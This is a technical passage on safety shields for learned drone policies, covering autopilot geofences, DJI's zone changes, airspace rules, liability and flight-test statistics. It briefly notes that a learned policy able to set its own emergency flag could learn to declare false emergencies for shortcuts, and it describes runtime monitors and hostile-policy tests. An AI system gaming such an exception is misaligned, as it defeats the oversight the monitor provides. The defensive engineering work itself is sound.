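Users reported false alarms from geofences. In *Geofence Altitude Premature Trigger and Overshoot Loop*, a thread on the PX4 forum, one user found that the software calculated a vertical braking distance of about 5 m for a stationary drone, which would trigger a 120 m ceiling at 115 m. In another thread, *False Geofence Trigger*, a user suspected that the fence's prediction was wrong after the fence responded although the drone did not appear to have reached it. Nobody confirmed the cause. Two forum threads can't show how common such errors were.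 A false alarm from a fence can end the flight, whereas an overly cautious shield blocks one action and the policy can choose another at the next step.

Prediction can work well if it accounts for the aircraft's real limits. The algorithm in *Geofencing Motion Planning for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Using an Anticipatory Range Control Algorithm* (Thomas and Sarhadi, 2024) checks whether the aircraft's turning circle would intersect the fence, so that the aircraft turns before reaching the boundary. Such a fence is already close to a shield that enforces a single rule.

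#### ArduPilot's version

ArduPilot also combines a cylinder around the home position with circles and polygons. If the operator draws several permitted areas, the drone must normally stay where they all overlap. ArduPilot's *Fences* describes a margin setting, which is the distance the drone must keep from a horizontal boundary. ArduPilot can warn the operator when the drone comes closer than this, and it uses the margin for avoidance and route planning.

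In one flight mode, Loiter, a multirotor with obstacle avoidance set up normally stops before it reaches the fence, according to ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*. Fixed-wing aircraft lack this feature. For them, the documentation recommends planning the fence around the path the aircraft flies when the fence triggers a response, which usually means making the fence much larger than the protected area.

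A fixed-wing aircraft that breaches the fence can report the breach, return to the launch point or fly to a separate return point. According to ArduPilot's *GeoFencing*, the default return point is the geometric centre of the breached fence. This works for a round or square permitted area, but the centre of a U-shaped area can lie outside it.

Multirotors also have backup fences, which lie 20 m beyond the fence the drone has crossed and trigger the response again (ArduPilot, *Cylindrical Fence*). The documentation for polygon fences describes them too, but according to a reply in the ArduPilot forum thread *Geofence breach no backup fences*, the software creates them only for cylindrical fences.

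PX4's *GeofenceResult (UORB message)* defines the maximum altitude as height above home. ArduPilot does the same by default, but it can measure from sea level or from the terrain instead. With the terrain option, the drone cannot take off until terrain data is available, and ArduPilot treats the fence as breached if it cannot determine the height in flight.

### DJI's change from blocking to warning

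Operators of PX4 and ArduPilot draw their own fences. DJI, the largest consumer drone brand, instead supplied a worldwide map of restricted zones with its products. According to Vagal and colleagues (2021), a DJI drone could not take off inside a no-fly zone. If it flew toward one, the pilot received warnings in a surrounding zone. If it then entered the no-fly zone, the pilot could no longer control it and it landed.

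DJI introduced this system in 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules. In January 2024 it began to replace the system in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and DJI planned to include the remaining EU countries in January 2025. The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). The flight apps there now show data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the former no-fly zones appear as "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot receives an alert but remains in control.

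In a second statement, DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had not required geofencing of the kind DJI used. They had instead chosen measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity. The old system also delayed legal flights, a particular problem for emergency services. A pilot could get instant official approval to fly near an airport but still have to wait for DJI to review an application and unlock the drone. Finally, DJI had based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map.

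DJI also stated that the system had always been for education, not enforcement. That may have been its purpose, but software that blocks takeoff does enforce a limit. DJI's announcement describes the system as a way to prevent pilots from unintentionally flying in restricted airspace.

Some critics of the change linked it to politics. DJI rejected that link and said it had found no evidence of increased risk after the similar change in Europe. It published no incident figures with this statement, and the European system had been in place for only about a year. The main safety objection is that a warning helps only pilots who notice and act on it, whereas a block also stops pilots who do not know the rules.

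This difference matters more with a learned policy. A warning in an app has no effect on a program that does not receive it, so a drone flying without an attentive pilot needs software that enforces the boundary. DJI's change affected its map of official zones, not every kind of fence. The Matrice 4D, for example, can still turn back at one fence and stop its motors at another.

### NASA's Safeguard

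NASA's Safeguard is a device that monitors the drone's position independently of the autopilot. According to Vagal and colleagues, it combines keep-in and keep-out fences and surrounds a no-fly zone with a warning boundary, with a termination boundary inside it. If the drone reaches the termination boundary, the device ends the flight.

The termination boundary has to be well outside the no-fly zone, because a drone keeps moving forward as it falls. By the ballistic formula for the ground risk buffer, a delivery drone whose motors stop at a height of 100 m and a speed of 10 m/s lands 45 m further on. With 5 m for the delay and 3 m for position error, the boundary must be 53 m from the zone. The warning boundary has to be farther out, so that the autopilot or the pilot has time to stop the drone before it reaches the termination boundary.

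An independent device protects against faults that affect both the policy and the autopilot. A shield on the companion computer that gets the drone's position from PX4 cannot detect an error in that position, and neither can PX4's own fence. A separate device with its own receiver may detect the error. But a device that can only end the flight is a last resort, because a falling drone can injure people.

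### Shield and geofence side by side

The table compares an automaton shield with the ordinary fences in PX4 and ArduPilot.

| | Automaton shield | Geofence in the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Each action the policy proposes | The drone's position, whoever is flying |
| Look-ahead | As far as the model needs to rule out a breach | Often none, though some versions stop at a margin |
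| Memory | Can count time, visits and expiring permissions | Keeps a record of breaches, but not of earlier events that a rule depends on |
| Wind | The model includes a wind bound | The operator has to allow for wind in the margin |
| Who can override it | The autopilot's failsafes, and a pilot who takes control | A pilot, in many modes, or a more severe failsafe |
| Who maintains the map | The engineers who compute the shield | The operator, who draws and uploads the fence |
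| Evidence of correctness | A proof that holds for the model and the written rules | Software tests and experience from flights |

The shield's proof is stronger evidence than flight experience only if its model matches the drone. A geofence needs no model of the policy, the rotors or the wind to detect that the drone has crossed a boundary. It can therefore catch failures that the shield's designers did not think of, such as a frozen shield or a wind bound set too low. But it often catches them too late, so engineers have good reason to use both.

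### Running both on one drone

On the delivery drone, the policy and the shield run on the companion computer and the fence runs on the autopilot, so the fence keeps working if the companion computer crashes. PX4 version 1.17 introduced an experimental way to run a neural network on the autopilot in place of the standard multirotor controller. A policy run this way would share a processor with the fence, and a single fault could affect both.

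The fence needs to be far enough outside the zone for a drone that crosses it to stop before the real edge. A distance of 20.5 m is enough for a drone flying at 10 m/s in still air. Engineers then add a rule to the shield's specification that the drone must never cross the drawn fence. As long as the shield works, the autopilot does not have to respond.

The shield and the geofence both use PX4's position estimate, so an error in the estimate shifts both in the same way. They need only a small gap between them to allow for differences in timing. With a gap of 2 m, the drone can hover as close as 22.5 m from the zone. In the gusty tailwind, where the margin is 33 m, it has to stay at least 35 m away.

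This backup takes up a lot of space. With the shield alone, the drone could slow down and fly much closer to the zone. The fence cannot use the same speed-dependent margin, because it has to work when the shield has failed and the drone may be arriving at full speed. Lowering the autopilot's maximum speed, for example, would recover some of the space. With a 5 m/s limit in still air, the fence could be 8.6 m from the zone.

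The shield's software should also check before take-off that the fence is active. If a fence fails to load completely, PX4 version 1.18 clears it and informs the operator instead of leaving part of it in place, so a drone that takes off despite the message has no fence.

### When the two disagree

The most dangerous conflict arises when the geofence triggers a return flight. The delivery customer lives on the far side of the no-fly zone, so the drone takes a legal 900 m detour to get there. If it then drifts across a keep-in fence near the customer's house and the operator has set the fence response to "return", the stable version of PX4 normally flies straight to its home position or a rally point (an alternative landing site), whichever is nearest. Without a rally point, it takes the 600 m route home through the no-fly zone. The shield cannot block this because the autopilot now generates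 the commands itself, and they no longer pass through the companion computer.

According to PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*, the development version plans most returns around the fences loaded on the autopilot. But it can't plan around a zone that exists only in the shield's map, such as a temporary closure the companion computer received during the flight. Engineers therefore have to send every new zone to both the shield and the autopilot.

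Even a complete map does not guarantee a legal return. If the planner finds no route, it falls back to a straight line. This can happen when safety margins close a narrow passage, when the destination is too close to a fence, or when the map is too complex. By default the planner can handle 100 points and counts each circle as eight, so 13 circular zones are too many. If the straight line crosses another fence whose response is termination, PX4 carries out the termination. A small drift across one boundary can therefore end with the drone falling into a no-fly zone. ArduPilot's fixed-wing software, by contrast, records further breaches but does not act on them while it carries out a response that changes the flight mode. The aircraft keeps flying, but it can cross a second zone on the way.

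Height can cause the same problem. A multirotor far from its return point normally climbs to a minimum altitude, 60 m by default, before flying back. If the shield is keeping the drone below a local ceiling of 50 m, this climb breaks the limit within seconds. PX4's route planning is purely horizontal and does not change the climb.

For the delivery drone, a simple solution is a rally point on the customer's side of the zone, with a clear path to it and close enough to be the nearest destination. The drone can then land without crossing the zone. For missions with fixed waypoints, ArduPilot's *Using DO_RETURN_PATH_START Mission Command* describes another solution. The operator marks a section of the planned route, and a returning vehicle joins it instead of flying directly across an exclusion fence. Where engineers cannot ensure a legal return, they should choose another response, such as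 holding position, or have the shield keep the drone out.

Other conflicts interrupt legal flights. Suppose the delivery drone has permission to cross the no-fly zone for 60 seconds. The shield lets it in, but the fence has no record of the permission and responds at the edge. The operator has to change the fence as well as the shield, then restore the fence after the crossing. DJI's users had a similar problem when the authorities had approved a flight but the drone still would not take off.

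A ceiling can also produce false alarms on hilly ground. If the drone flies 100 m above a hill 40 m higher than its home position, a PX4 fence set to 120 m above home would trigger, although the drone is within the legal limit. ArduPilot's terrain option avoids this if the fence and the shield use the same terrain data.

After the fence intervenes, the policy cannot continue from where it stopped, because the drone has moved and a permission may have expired. The shield should therefore keep updating its automaton from the drone's actual position while the autopilot is in control. PX4 publishes messages that identify the type of fence limit triggered and the autopilot's response, and software on the companion computer can use PX4's breach flags to recognise the takeover. Before the policy resumes control, the drone must be back in the safe set, as after any recovery. It must also be back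 within the fence, and the pilot or operator must have ended the autopilot's response.

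## Connecting the shield to airspace law and traffic management

The shield and the autopilot's fence can enforce only the limits loaded into them. The general height limit stays the same for years, but other limits last for a single football match or take effect as soon as an authority announces them. Engineers therefore have to supply the shield with legal data for as long as it is in use, in a form its automaton can use.

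### Height limits and their exceptions

The United States limits drones to 400 feet (122 m) above the ground, and Europe limits them to 120 m from the nearest ground. Both make an exception for tall structures, but the American one is much more generous. Within 122 m of a 150 m mast, a drone in the United States may climb to 272 m. In Europe the limit at the same mast is 165 m, because the drone may fly no more than 15 m above the top of the obstacle. The European exception applies only within 50 m horizontally of artificial obstacles taller than 105 m, and only if the organisation responsible for the obstacle has requested the flight. A shield can compute the American limit from a map of structures, but for the European one it also needs an input that records this request.

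The American exception applies in Class G and Class E airspace, according to the FAA's *If I operate my drone within 400 Ft. radius or 400 Ft*, but it does not replace authorisation from air traffic control. The drone still needs that authorisation in Class D airspace, which surrounds many airports with a control tower.

Weather can lower the American ceiling further. eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* requires small drones to stay at least 500 feet below clouds. If the cloud base is 700 feet above the ground, the drone may fly no higher than 200 feet (61 m). Airspace maps do not contain this limit, so the operator has to enter the cloud base or connect the shield to a weather service.

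### Permission for controlled airspace

Pilots of small drones in the United States need authorisation before flying in Class B, C or D airspace and in the Class E areas that reach the ground around some airports. Most apply through LAANC, an automated system they reach through apps from FAA-approved companies. According to the FAA's *Part 107 Airspace Authorizations*, the system approves flights almost immediately if they stay below the altitude already cleared for that location. Flights above that altitude, up to 400 feet, need further coordination, and pilots can apply up to 90 days ahead.

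A shield treats each authorisation as an altitude ceiling that applies in one place for a limited time. Suppose the ceiling drops from 200 to 100 feet at a boundary. A drone moving forward at 10 m/s and descending at 3 m/s needs about 10 seconds to descend 100 feet (30 m), so it must start descending about 100 m before the boundary. Solving the safety game gives this distance if the game's model includes height.

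The FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)* says that pilots with an authorisation must still check official notices, the weather and all airspace restrictions. The FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs* describes LAANC as working at the planning stage, so a shield that relied on it alone could miss a closure announced after take-off.

The data can also be incomplete, because the FAA's *LAANC USS Performance Rules* allow the companies to leave out restrictions that do not apply at or below 400 feet. This does not affect most small drones, but a drone inspecting the top of the 150 m mast could enter a restricted volume that is missing from its map.

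### Temporary restrictions

Restrictions with a published timetable are the easiest for a shield to handle, because its automaton can count down to them. During the 2026 football World Cup, the FAA restricted flights over stadiums on match days and over related fan events. Pilots who miss the announcement can get into serious trouble. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a 26-year-old man who faced charges after trying to film a church in Houston.

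On 16 October 2026, the FAA announced a drone restriction along the Mexican border, with immediate effect and no end date (Ryan, 2026, *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border*). It bans unauthorised drone flights within one nautical mile (1,852 m) north of the border, from the ground to 400 feet. A drone flying right beside the border when the ban began would have needed just over three minutes to leave at 10 m/s. Its shield would have needed the fallback rule for zones that appear around a drone, and that rule would have had to allow at least 186 one-second steps for the drone to leave.

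Some restrictions cannot be drawn on a map. In January 2026, the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of the Department of Homeland Security's mobile assets, including ground convoys. FLYING's *FAA Limits Drones Over DHS Assets, Igniting Civil Liberties Concerns* points out that operators could not identify these convoys in real time. Without the convoys' positions, a shield cannot determine whether the drone is inside the zone.

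### The American proposal for critical sites

In May 2026, the FAA (2026) proposed a permanent system of drone restrictions around critical sites, which Congress had requested ten years earlier. Operators of fixed sites in 16 sectors, including energy, chemicals, dams and health care, could apply for a restriction but would have to show that it was necessary for aviation safety, for the protection of people and property on the ground, or for national or homeland security.

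Each restriction would reach from the ground to 400 feet, or higher over some tall structures. It could apply all year or for up to 290 consecutive days a year. The FAA's *Restricting Drones Near Critical Infrastructure Sites* (2026) gives a renewable five-year term. The public could comment until 5 August, a month longer than first planned (Ryan, *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The rule is still a proposal, so a shield should not enforce it yet.

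The boundary would have to lie within the applicant's property, so there could be no buffer beyond the property line. The delivery drone would therefore need its whole stopping margin outside that line. The FAA assumes more than 9,000 restricted sites in its cost estimate, so a shield would have to load the relevant ones for each route.

Most of these zones would not be closed to everyone. Operators with certain FAA approvals could cross a standard zone if they notified the site, broadcast the drone's identity and crossed in the shortest practicable time. In the notation used earlier, with *site* true inside the zone, the first two conditions become:

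- ¬site W notified: the drone stays out until the operator has notified the site.
- G (site → broadcasting): the drone broadcasts its identity whenever it is inside.

The third needs a time limit, which the engineers would have to choose. A drone flying at 10 m/s takes 40 seconds to cross a site 400 m wide, so they might allow 60 seconds. Hovering would then be a poor replacement action inside the zone because it uses up the allowed time. The shield can't guarantee the broadcasting rule, because if the transmitter fails halfway across, the drone breaks the rule whatever it does next. The shield can only keep a drone with a faulty transmitter from entering and, if the transmitter fails inside, fly the drone out of the zone quickly.

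Sensitive sites could receive a special restriction that requires drones to have approval from both the FAA and the agency responsible for the site. The shield should treat such a zone as closed until it has a record of both approvals.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone throughout the flight, so a delivery route that extends beyond their sight needs a waiver or other approval. The planned Part 108 would set standard rules for flights beyond visual line of sight, and its companion, Part 146, would regulate companies that provide traffic services.

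The FAA published the Part 108 proposal in August 2025 but missed the 7 December 2026 deadline for issuing the final rule. On 8 December the rule was still with the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had been reviewing it since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

One dispute concerns right of way. Part 107 requires a small drone to give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. Exceptions include aircraft using airports or flying over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, wants to keep the current principle and require drones to detect other aircraft whether or not those aircraft broadcast their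 position.

The outcome will determine when a drone must move aside for an approaching aircraft and when it may stay in its corridor. Engineers can prepare for either result by keeping the right-of-way rule in a separate automaton, which they can replace without rewriting the others.

### Warning the pilot or blocking the drone

European law requires many drones to have geo-awareness, a function that compares the drone's position with official zone data and warns the remote pilot of a possible breach. The product rules, in Delegated Regulation 2019/945, also require a warning when positioning is too poor for the function to work, but they do not require the drone to stop in either case.

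A useful warning has to come much earlier than a block. If a pilot takes five seconds to react, the delivery drone travels 50 m before it starts to brake. With 12.5 m for braking and 3 m for position error, the warning must come 65.5 m from the boundary, whereas the shield intervenes at 20.5 m.

Manufacturers may add a function that keeps the drone out of an area, but the regulation requires it to work smoothly with the flight controls without making the flight less safe. The pilot must also receive clear information when the function blocks the drone from entering. A shield on such a drone should therefore report to the pilot whenever it blocks an action at an airspace boundary.

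China's mandatory standard for small civil drones, GB 42590-2023, took effect in June 2024. It goes beyond warnings by requiring an electronic fence, the term Chinese drone rules use for hardware and software that work with the flight controller to stop a drone from entering a marked area. A shield there would have to operate alongside the manufacturer's fence, and the drone could fly only where both allowed it.

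The American proposal for critical sites would create legal boundaries but no electronic ones. The FAA describes each restriction as a "virtual no trespassing sign". Manufacturers could use the public database to build their own electronic boundaries. For a drone in the United States, a shield would therefore be a voluntary way to comply with the law.

### From a flight plan to a corridor rule

When many drones share low airspace, traffic management services check their flight plans against one another. Europe's version is called U-space, and operators in airspace designated for it must use certified providers for four services: identification over a network, geo-awareness, flight authorisation and information about other traffic. The FAA has begun accepting American providers that keep flight plans from conflicting.

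The process has five steps:

1. The operator files the route as a series of volumes, each with a start and an end time.
2. The provider checks whether any of them overlaps another approved flight or a restriction.
3. If there is no conflict, the provider approves the plan. Otherwise the operator changes the route, the height or the time.
4. The operator activates the approval just before take-off.
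5. During the flight, a monitoring service compares the drone's position with the approved volumes.

Suppose the delivery drone files its 900 m detour as three volumes, each 300 m long and 60 m wide. They extend from 60 to 90 m above the ground, and the last one also reaches down to the customer's garden. The drone cruises at 75 m and descends at 3 m/s, so landing takes 25 seconds. The times in the table start when the drone reaches its cruising height.

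| Volume | Planned flight | Reserved time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–30 s | 0–45 s |
| 2 | 30–60 s | 15–75 s |
| 3, including landing | 60–115 s | 45–130 s |

Two flights conflict only if their volumes overlap horizontally, vertically and in time. Two periods, from a to b and from c to d, overlap if

max(a, c) < min(b, d).

Suppose another operator wants to cross volume 2 at the same height from 70 to 100 seconds. The later of the two start times is 70 seconds and the earlier of the two end times is 75, so the flights conflict for five seconds. Under EU Implementing Regulation 2021/664, the earlier request takes precedence if both flights have the same priority. The second operator can start five seconds later or fly above 90 m.

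#### Giving the corridor a clock

The approved plan becomes a corridor rule whose boundaries change with time. Let v₁ be true when the drone is inside volume 1 during its reserved time, and define v₂ and v₃ in the same way. The rule is

G (landed ∨ v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ v₃).

The automaton needs a clock with 131 values, from 0 to 130 seconds. Combining these with the 10,000 cells for horizontal position and speed gives 1.31 million states, before adding height.

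Hovering in this corridor becomes a breach when the reserved time ends, whereas in a permanent corridor the drone can hover until its battery runs low. A drone hovering halfway along volume 1 still has 150 m to fly, which takes 15 seconds at 10 m/s. It must therefore leave slightly before second 30, to allow for acceleration. The shield must block any hover command that would keep the drone there too long.

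Wind can make the plan impossible. If a headwind reduces the drone's ground speed to 8 m/s, it reaches the end of the route after 112.5 seconds and lands after 137.5, which is 7.5 seconds too late. If the wind bound allows for such a headwind, the safety game marks the starting state as dangerous and the shield blocks take-off. The operator must then request more time. The shield can detect this problem on the ground, whereas a monitoring service would report it only in flight.

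#### When a drone leaves its volume

Each U-space authorisation specifies how far the drone may deviate from its plan. Where a country requires conformance monitoring, the service alerts the operator when the drone exceeds these limits. It also alerts nearby drone operators, other service providers and air traffic control, but the alerts do not bring the drone back within its limits.

An industry standard for exchanging flight plans, ASTM F3548-21, describes this process with four states. A plan is first "accepted" and then "activated". It becomes "nonconforming" if the drone leaves its volume but the operator expects it to return, and "contingent" if the drone can no longer follow the plan. The shield's automaton can track the same states, so that after the operator declares a contingency, the shield stops steering the drone toward a corridor that is no longer valid.

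The shield has to act before there is anything for the monitoring service to report. In the 60 m wide volumes, the shield's still-air margins take up 41 m and leave the drone a strip 19 m wide, unless the shield also limits sideways speed. Providers can change or withdraw an approval during the flight when a new restriction appears. The shield then needs new corridor times as well as the new zone.

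### Late and contradictory data

A correct shield can still enforce an outdated map. If the drone downloads restrictions every five minutes, it can fly 3 km before it receives a new one, which is more than the width of the strip along the Mexican border. Checking every ten seconds reduces the distance to 100 m, but only while the radio link works.

Engineers can set a maximum age for the data. For example, the shield might stop the drone from entering a new section of its route if the last update is more than 60 seconds old. This rule needs an exception for leaving a zone or landing, since a lost link could otherwise trap the drone where it is.

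Contradictory data is harder to handle. A pilot has to obey both an authorisation and a temporary closure for the same place, so these do not really contradict each other. But two services may give different outlines or end times for the same zone. Treating every disputed area as closed is the cautious choice, but it could close the drone's only way home or put the drone inside a forbidden zone even though it has not moved. A reasonable compromise is to forbid entry to disputed areas but allow the drone to leave through them. The shield cannot determine which source is correct, so the operator has to settle that with the authority.

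### When leaving the corridor is safer

Suppose a rescue helicopter descends towards the delivery drone's corridor. The drone may need to move 100 m to one side, but the corridor rule forbids it. Engineers can add an exception:

G (corridor ∨ emergency).

The policy must not be able to set *emergency* itself, or it could learn to declare emergencies to take shortcuts. The signal should come from the pilot, the traffic service or a separate collision detector, and should expire after a fixed time. Rules about buildings and people should stay in force during an emergency.

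American law can allow such a manoeuvre. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 107 as far as necessary, and must send a written report if the FAA asks for one. However, this permission covers only Part 107. Under the proposal for critical sites, the FAA could designate some zones as national defence airspace, where unauthorised entry may be a crime under a separate law. An emergency signal should therefore not switch off every airspace rule.

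A shield can choose the smallest deviation that, according to its model, avoids the helicopter. People judge afterwards whether that deviation was legally necessary, using information the shield may not have had.

### Who is responsible

Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The pilot must ensure that the drone follows the rules and must be able to direct it to do so. A shield does not take over this responsibility, so if it fails to block an illegal action, the pilot can still face a fine or lose their licence.

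A shield that blocks too much can also create a legal problem. If it prevents the pilot from avoiding the helicopter, the pilot may no longer have the control that Part 107 requires. The pilot therefore needs an override, even though the shield's guarantee ends when they use it. The shield should restrict the policy's commands by default and let the pilot's emergency commands through.

A shield's developer may be liable for damage. The new European product liability directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, so someone injured because of a defective shield could claim compensation from its manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover a fine for entering a zone without causing harm, but the operator might recover the fine under a contract with the supplier.

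To explain a breach, investigators need the map version, the time of its last update and a record of any override use, as well as the flight data described earlier. If the map was current, the wind stayed within its bound and nobody used the override, the breach points to a fault in the shield, its model or the drone. If the map was a day old, the pilot will have to explain why they took off without the check for new restrictions that Part 107 requires before every flight.

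## Testing the shield before relying on it

Before a drone enters service, engineers can look for the faults in the shield, its model or its rules that investigators would look for after a breach. The statement "the shield keeps the drone legal" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | What this evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The shield enforces its rules in the model | A proof, and a check of the finished table | A drone that brakes less sharply than the model assumes |
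| The model covers the real drone | Flights and their logs, in real wind | A rare fault that no test included |
| The rules match the law | Review by someone who knows the law and did not write the rules | A legal requirement that the reviewer also overlooks |

Even if the algorithm has been proven correct, the program that implements it can contain a bug. Engineers can guard against this with a second, much simpler program that reads the finished table. It checks that no state in the safe set breaks a rule, that every state in the set has at least one allowed action, and that every possible outcome of every allowed action stays in the set. Such a program can check the 82 million transitions in the earlier example in a single pass. A table that passes has these properties even if the program that produced it has a bug.

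Neither program can detect a model that does not fit the drone. For example, the proof for Molnar and colleagues' geofence filter assumes that the aircraft's nose always points almost exactly into the oncoming air, and simply capping the commands at what the aircraft can do would void the guarantee.

A simulation can test thousands of approaches to a boundary, but it includes only the effects programmed into it. Azeem and colleagues simulated a drone at speeds from 5 to 50 m/s, and it always slowed down over the last kilometre and stopped exactly at the boundary. Their satellite receiver had an error of up to about 2 m, so a real drone following the same control law could stop that far past the boundary. They have not yet tested the controller in flight.

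Test flights expose the shield to effects that nobody modelled, but only in that day's weather. The flight logs are often more informative than the fact that the drone stayed within its limits. At 100 steps a second, a ten-minute flight allows 60,000 comparisons between the drone's measured motion and the model's prediction. If even one comparison shows a disturbance above the model's wind bound, the model does not cover all of the drone's behaviour, even if the drone was far from any boundary.

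If the testers use the shield's own rules to decide what counts as a breach, neither flights nor simulations can show that those rules match the law. Someone else has to check the recorded flights against the text of the law.

### A test plan for the delivery drone

Engineers can draw a virtual no-fly zone over an empty field and load it into the shield as if it were real. A safety pilot stands by, and the autopilot's own fence surrounds the whole site. Because the zone exists only on the map, they can also rotate it to test approaches with a headwind, a tailwind and a crosswind within an hour, even in a steady west wind.

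| Test | How to run it | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds and angles | Approach at 2.5, 5, 10 and 12 m/s, head-on, at a shallow angle and into a corner | No breach, and later braking when the drone closes in slowly |
| Wind from each side | Repeat the approaches with the zone rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees | No breach in any wind up to the bound |
| Gust during braking | Add a 2 m/s push towards the zone just after braking starts, first in simulation | The drone still stops before the edge |
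| Delayed position | Hold back every position fix by one second | The shield detects the delay and brakes earlier |
| Lost position | Cut off the fixes 50 m and then 25 m from the edge | The drone stops or lands outside the zone |
| New zone in flight | Activate a zone 100 m, 30 m and 15 m ahead, then around the drone | No breach where the drone can still stop, and otherwise the shortest possible intrusion |
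| Hostile policy | Replace the learned policy with a program that always heads for the nearest edge | No breach, however long it keeps trying |

The one-second delay is realistic, since the receiver used by Azeem and colleagues updated only once a second. The delivery drone's still-air margin of 20.5 m allows for a position that is 0.1 seconds old. If the position is one second old, the drone flies 9 m further before it stops. The margin includes 3 m for position error, so even if the position is otherwise exact, the drone ends up 6 m inside the zone.

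A drone flying at 10 m/s needs 17.5 m to stop, so it can't avoid breaching a zone that appears 15 m ahead. The smallest possible intrusion is 2.5 m, so this test measures how well the shield limits the intrusion.

The most important test uses a hostile policy, because the shield's guarantee has to hold for every policy. A well-trained policy that stays away from the limits hardly tests the shield. In the F-16 flights described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a pilot acted as the hostile policy by trying to break the limits. A cruder test uses a program that always flies straight at the edge. Engineers can also train a policy in simulation by rewarding breaches, which may reveal weak points such as corners and expiring permissions.

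### What to measure

Engineers need five measures to test a shield, because a shield can do well on any one of them and still be useless. For example, a shield that never lets the drone take off prevents every breach but also prevents the drone from flying its mission.

- **Breaches** are approaches in which the drone enters the zone. A separate, more accurate receiver should record the position, because an error in the drone's own estimate would mislead the shield and the test alike.
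- **Depth of intrusion** is the greatest distance the drone travels inside the zone. For approaches without a breach, the closest distance to the edge is just as useful.
- **Share of actions blocked** is the number of blocked actions divided by all proposed actions.
- **Safe actions wrongly blocked** are those after which the drone could still have kept every rule.
- **Missions completed** is the share of flights that reach the customer. This measure requires the real delivery policy.

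Suppose the policy proposes 600 actions in ten minutes and the shield blocks 60 of them. Engineers replay the flight in a simulator with the recorded wind and find that 45 of the blocked actions were safe, as were all 540 accepted actions. The shield therefore blocked all 15 unsafe actions, but it also blocked 45 of the 585 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 7.7%.

Those 45 blocks may be correct, because the shield has to allow for gusts that could have come but did not. Engineers should therefore also check each blocked action against the model. If the action was safe even in the strongest modelled wind, the shield has a fault or its cells are too coarse. If it was not, the wind bound required the block.

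### How many approaches are enough

If the drone breaches the zone in a fraction p of approaches, the probability of n independent approaches without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a breach rate of 1%, 300 approaches would all succeed only 4.9% of the time. A clean record over 300 approaches therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a breach rate below about 1%. In general, the upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

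| Approaches without a breach | Upper limit on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The F-16 flights had 14 test points. Even if each had been an independent approach to a boundary, the results alone could not rule out a breach rate of 19%. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) describes 20 outdoor flights of a learned policy among obstacles, at up to 4 m/s and without a crash. These flights totaled only 589 m, too short a distance to rule out an average of one crash every 200 m.

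A delivery drone that approaches the zone 20 times a day would breach it about every five days if 1% of approaches ended in a breach, and about once in 14 years if 1 in 100,000 did. Testers need about 300,000 approaches without a breach to demonstrate the lower rate. At two minutes each, these take 10,000 hours, or 500 hours for each of 20 drones. If one approach ends in a breach, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

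The approaches must also be independent and resemble real operations. Three hundred approaches on one calm afternoon are weak evidence of how the shield performs in wind. If testers spread them evenly over 30 combinations of speed, angle and wind, each combination gets ten approaches, which support only a 26% upper limit on its failure rate. The 1% limit then applies to the average over all the combinations, and the shield could fail much more often in one of them.

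A simulator can easily run 300,000 approaches, but the result applies only to the simulated drone. If the simulator uses the same equations as the shield, a test with no violations mainly shows that the software has no obvious bugs. Engineers therefore need a more detailed simulator, and real flights to check its accuracy.

### Run-time assurance

Flight tests alone cannot establish very low breach rates, so aviation engineers try to avoid relying on complex components for safety. In run-time assurance, a simple, thoroughly checked component monitors a complex one and overrides it when necessary, so the safety argument rests mainly on the simple component. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works this way with a human pilot. When it predicts a crash into terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

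The relevant aviation standard is ASTM F3269. Its first version, from 2017, covered drones, and the 2021 version covers aircraft more generally. The standard separates the complex function from a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions, and a switch that selects whether the complex function or a recovery function controls the aircraft. On the delivery drone, the learned policy is the complex function, the shield's table is the monitor, and braking or landing is the recovery function.

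*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to intervene. A filter adjusts the command slightly. A switch substitutes a prepared manoeuvre and soon returns control. A latched system keeps control until the aircraft meets set conditions. An automaton shield usually acts as a switch, while most of the autopilot's fence responses are latched.

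Hobbs and colleagues also mention that conventional testing of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours. The study they cite is about miles driven by self-driving cars, not drone flights, so the calculation above is a better guide for drones.

#### A hazard analysis of a neural network behind a geofence

Hobbs and colleagues examined a planned flight test, nicknamed Have Leash, in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation with another. A filter would keep it inside a geofence and away from the lead aircraft. A separate monitor would watch limits such as speed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

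They listed the signals between all these components. For each signal, they considered what would happen if it came when it should not, never came, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. This method can find dangerous interactions even when every component works as designed.

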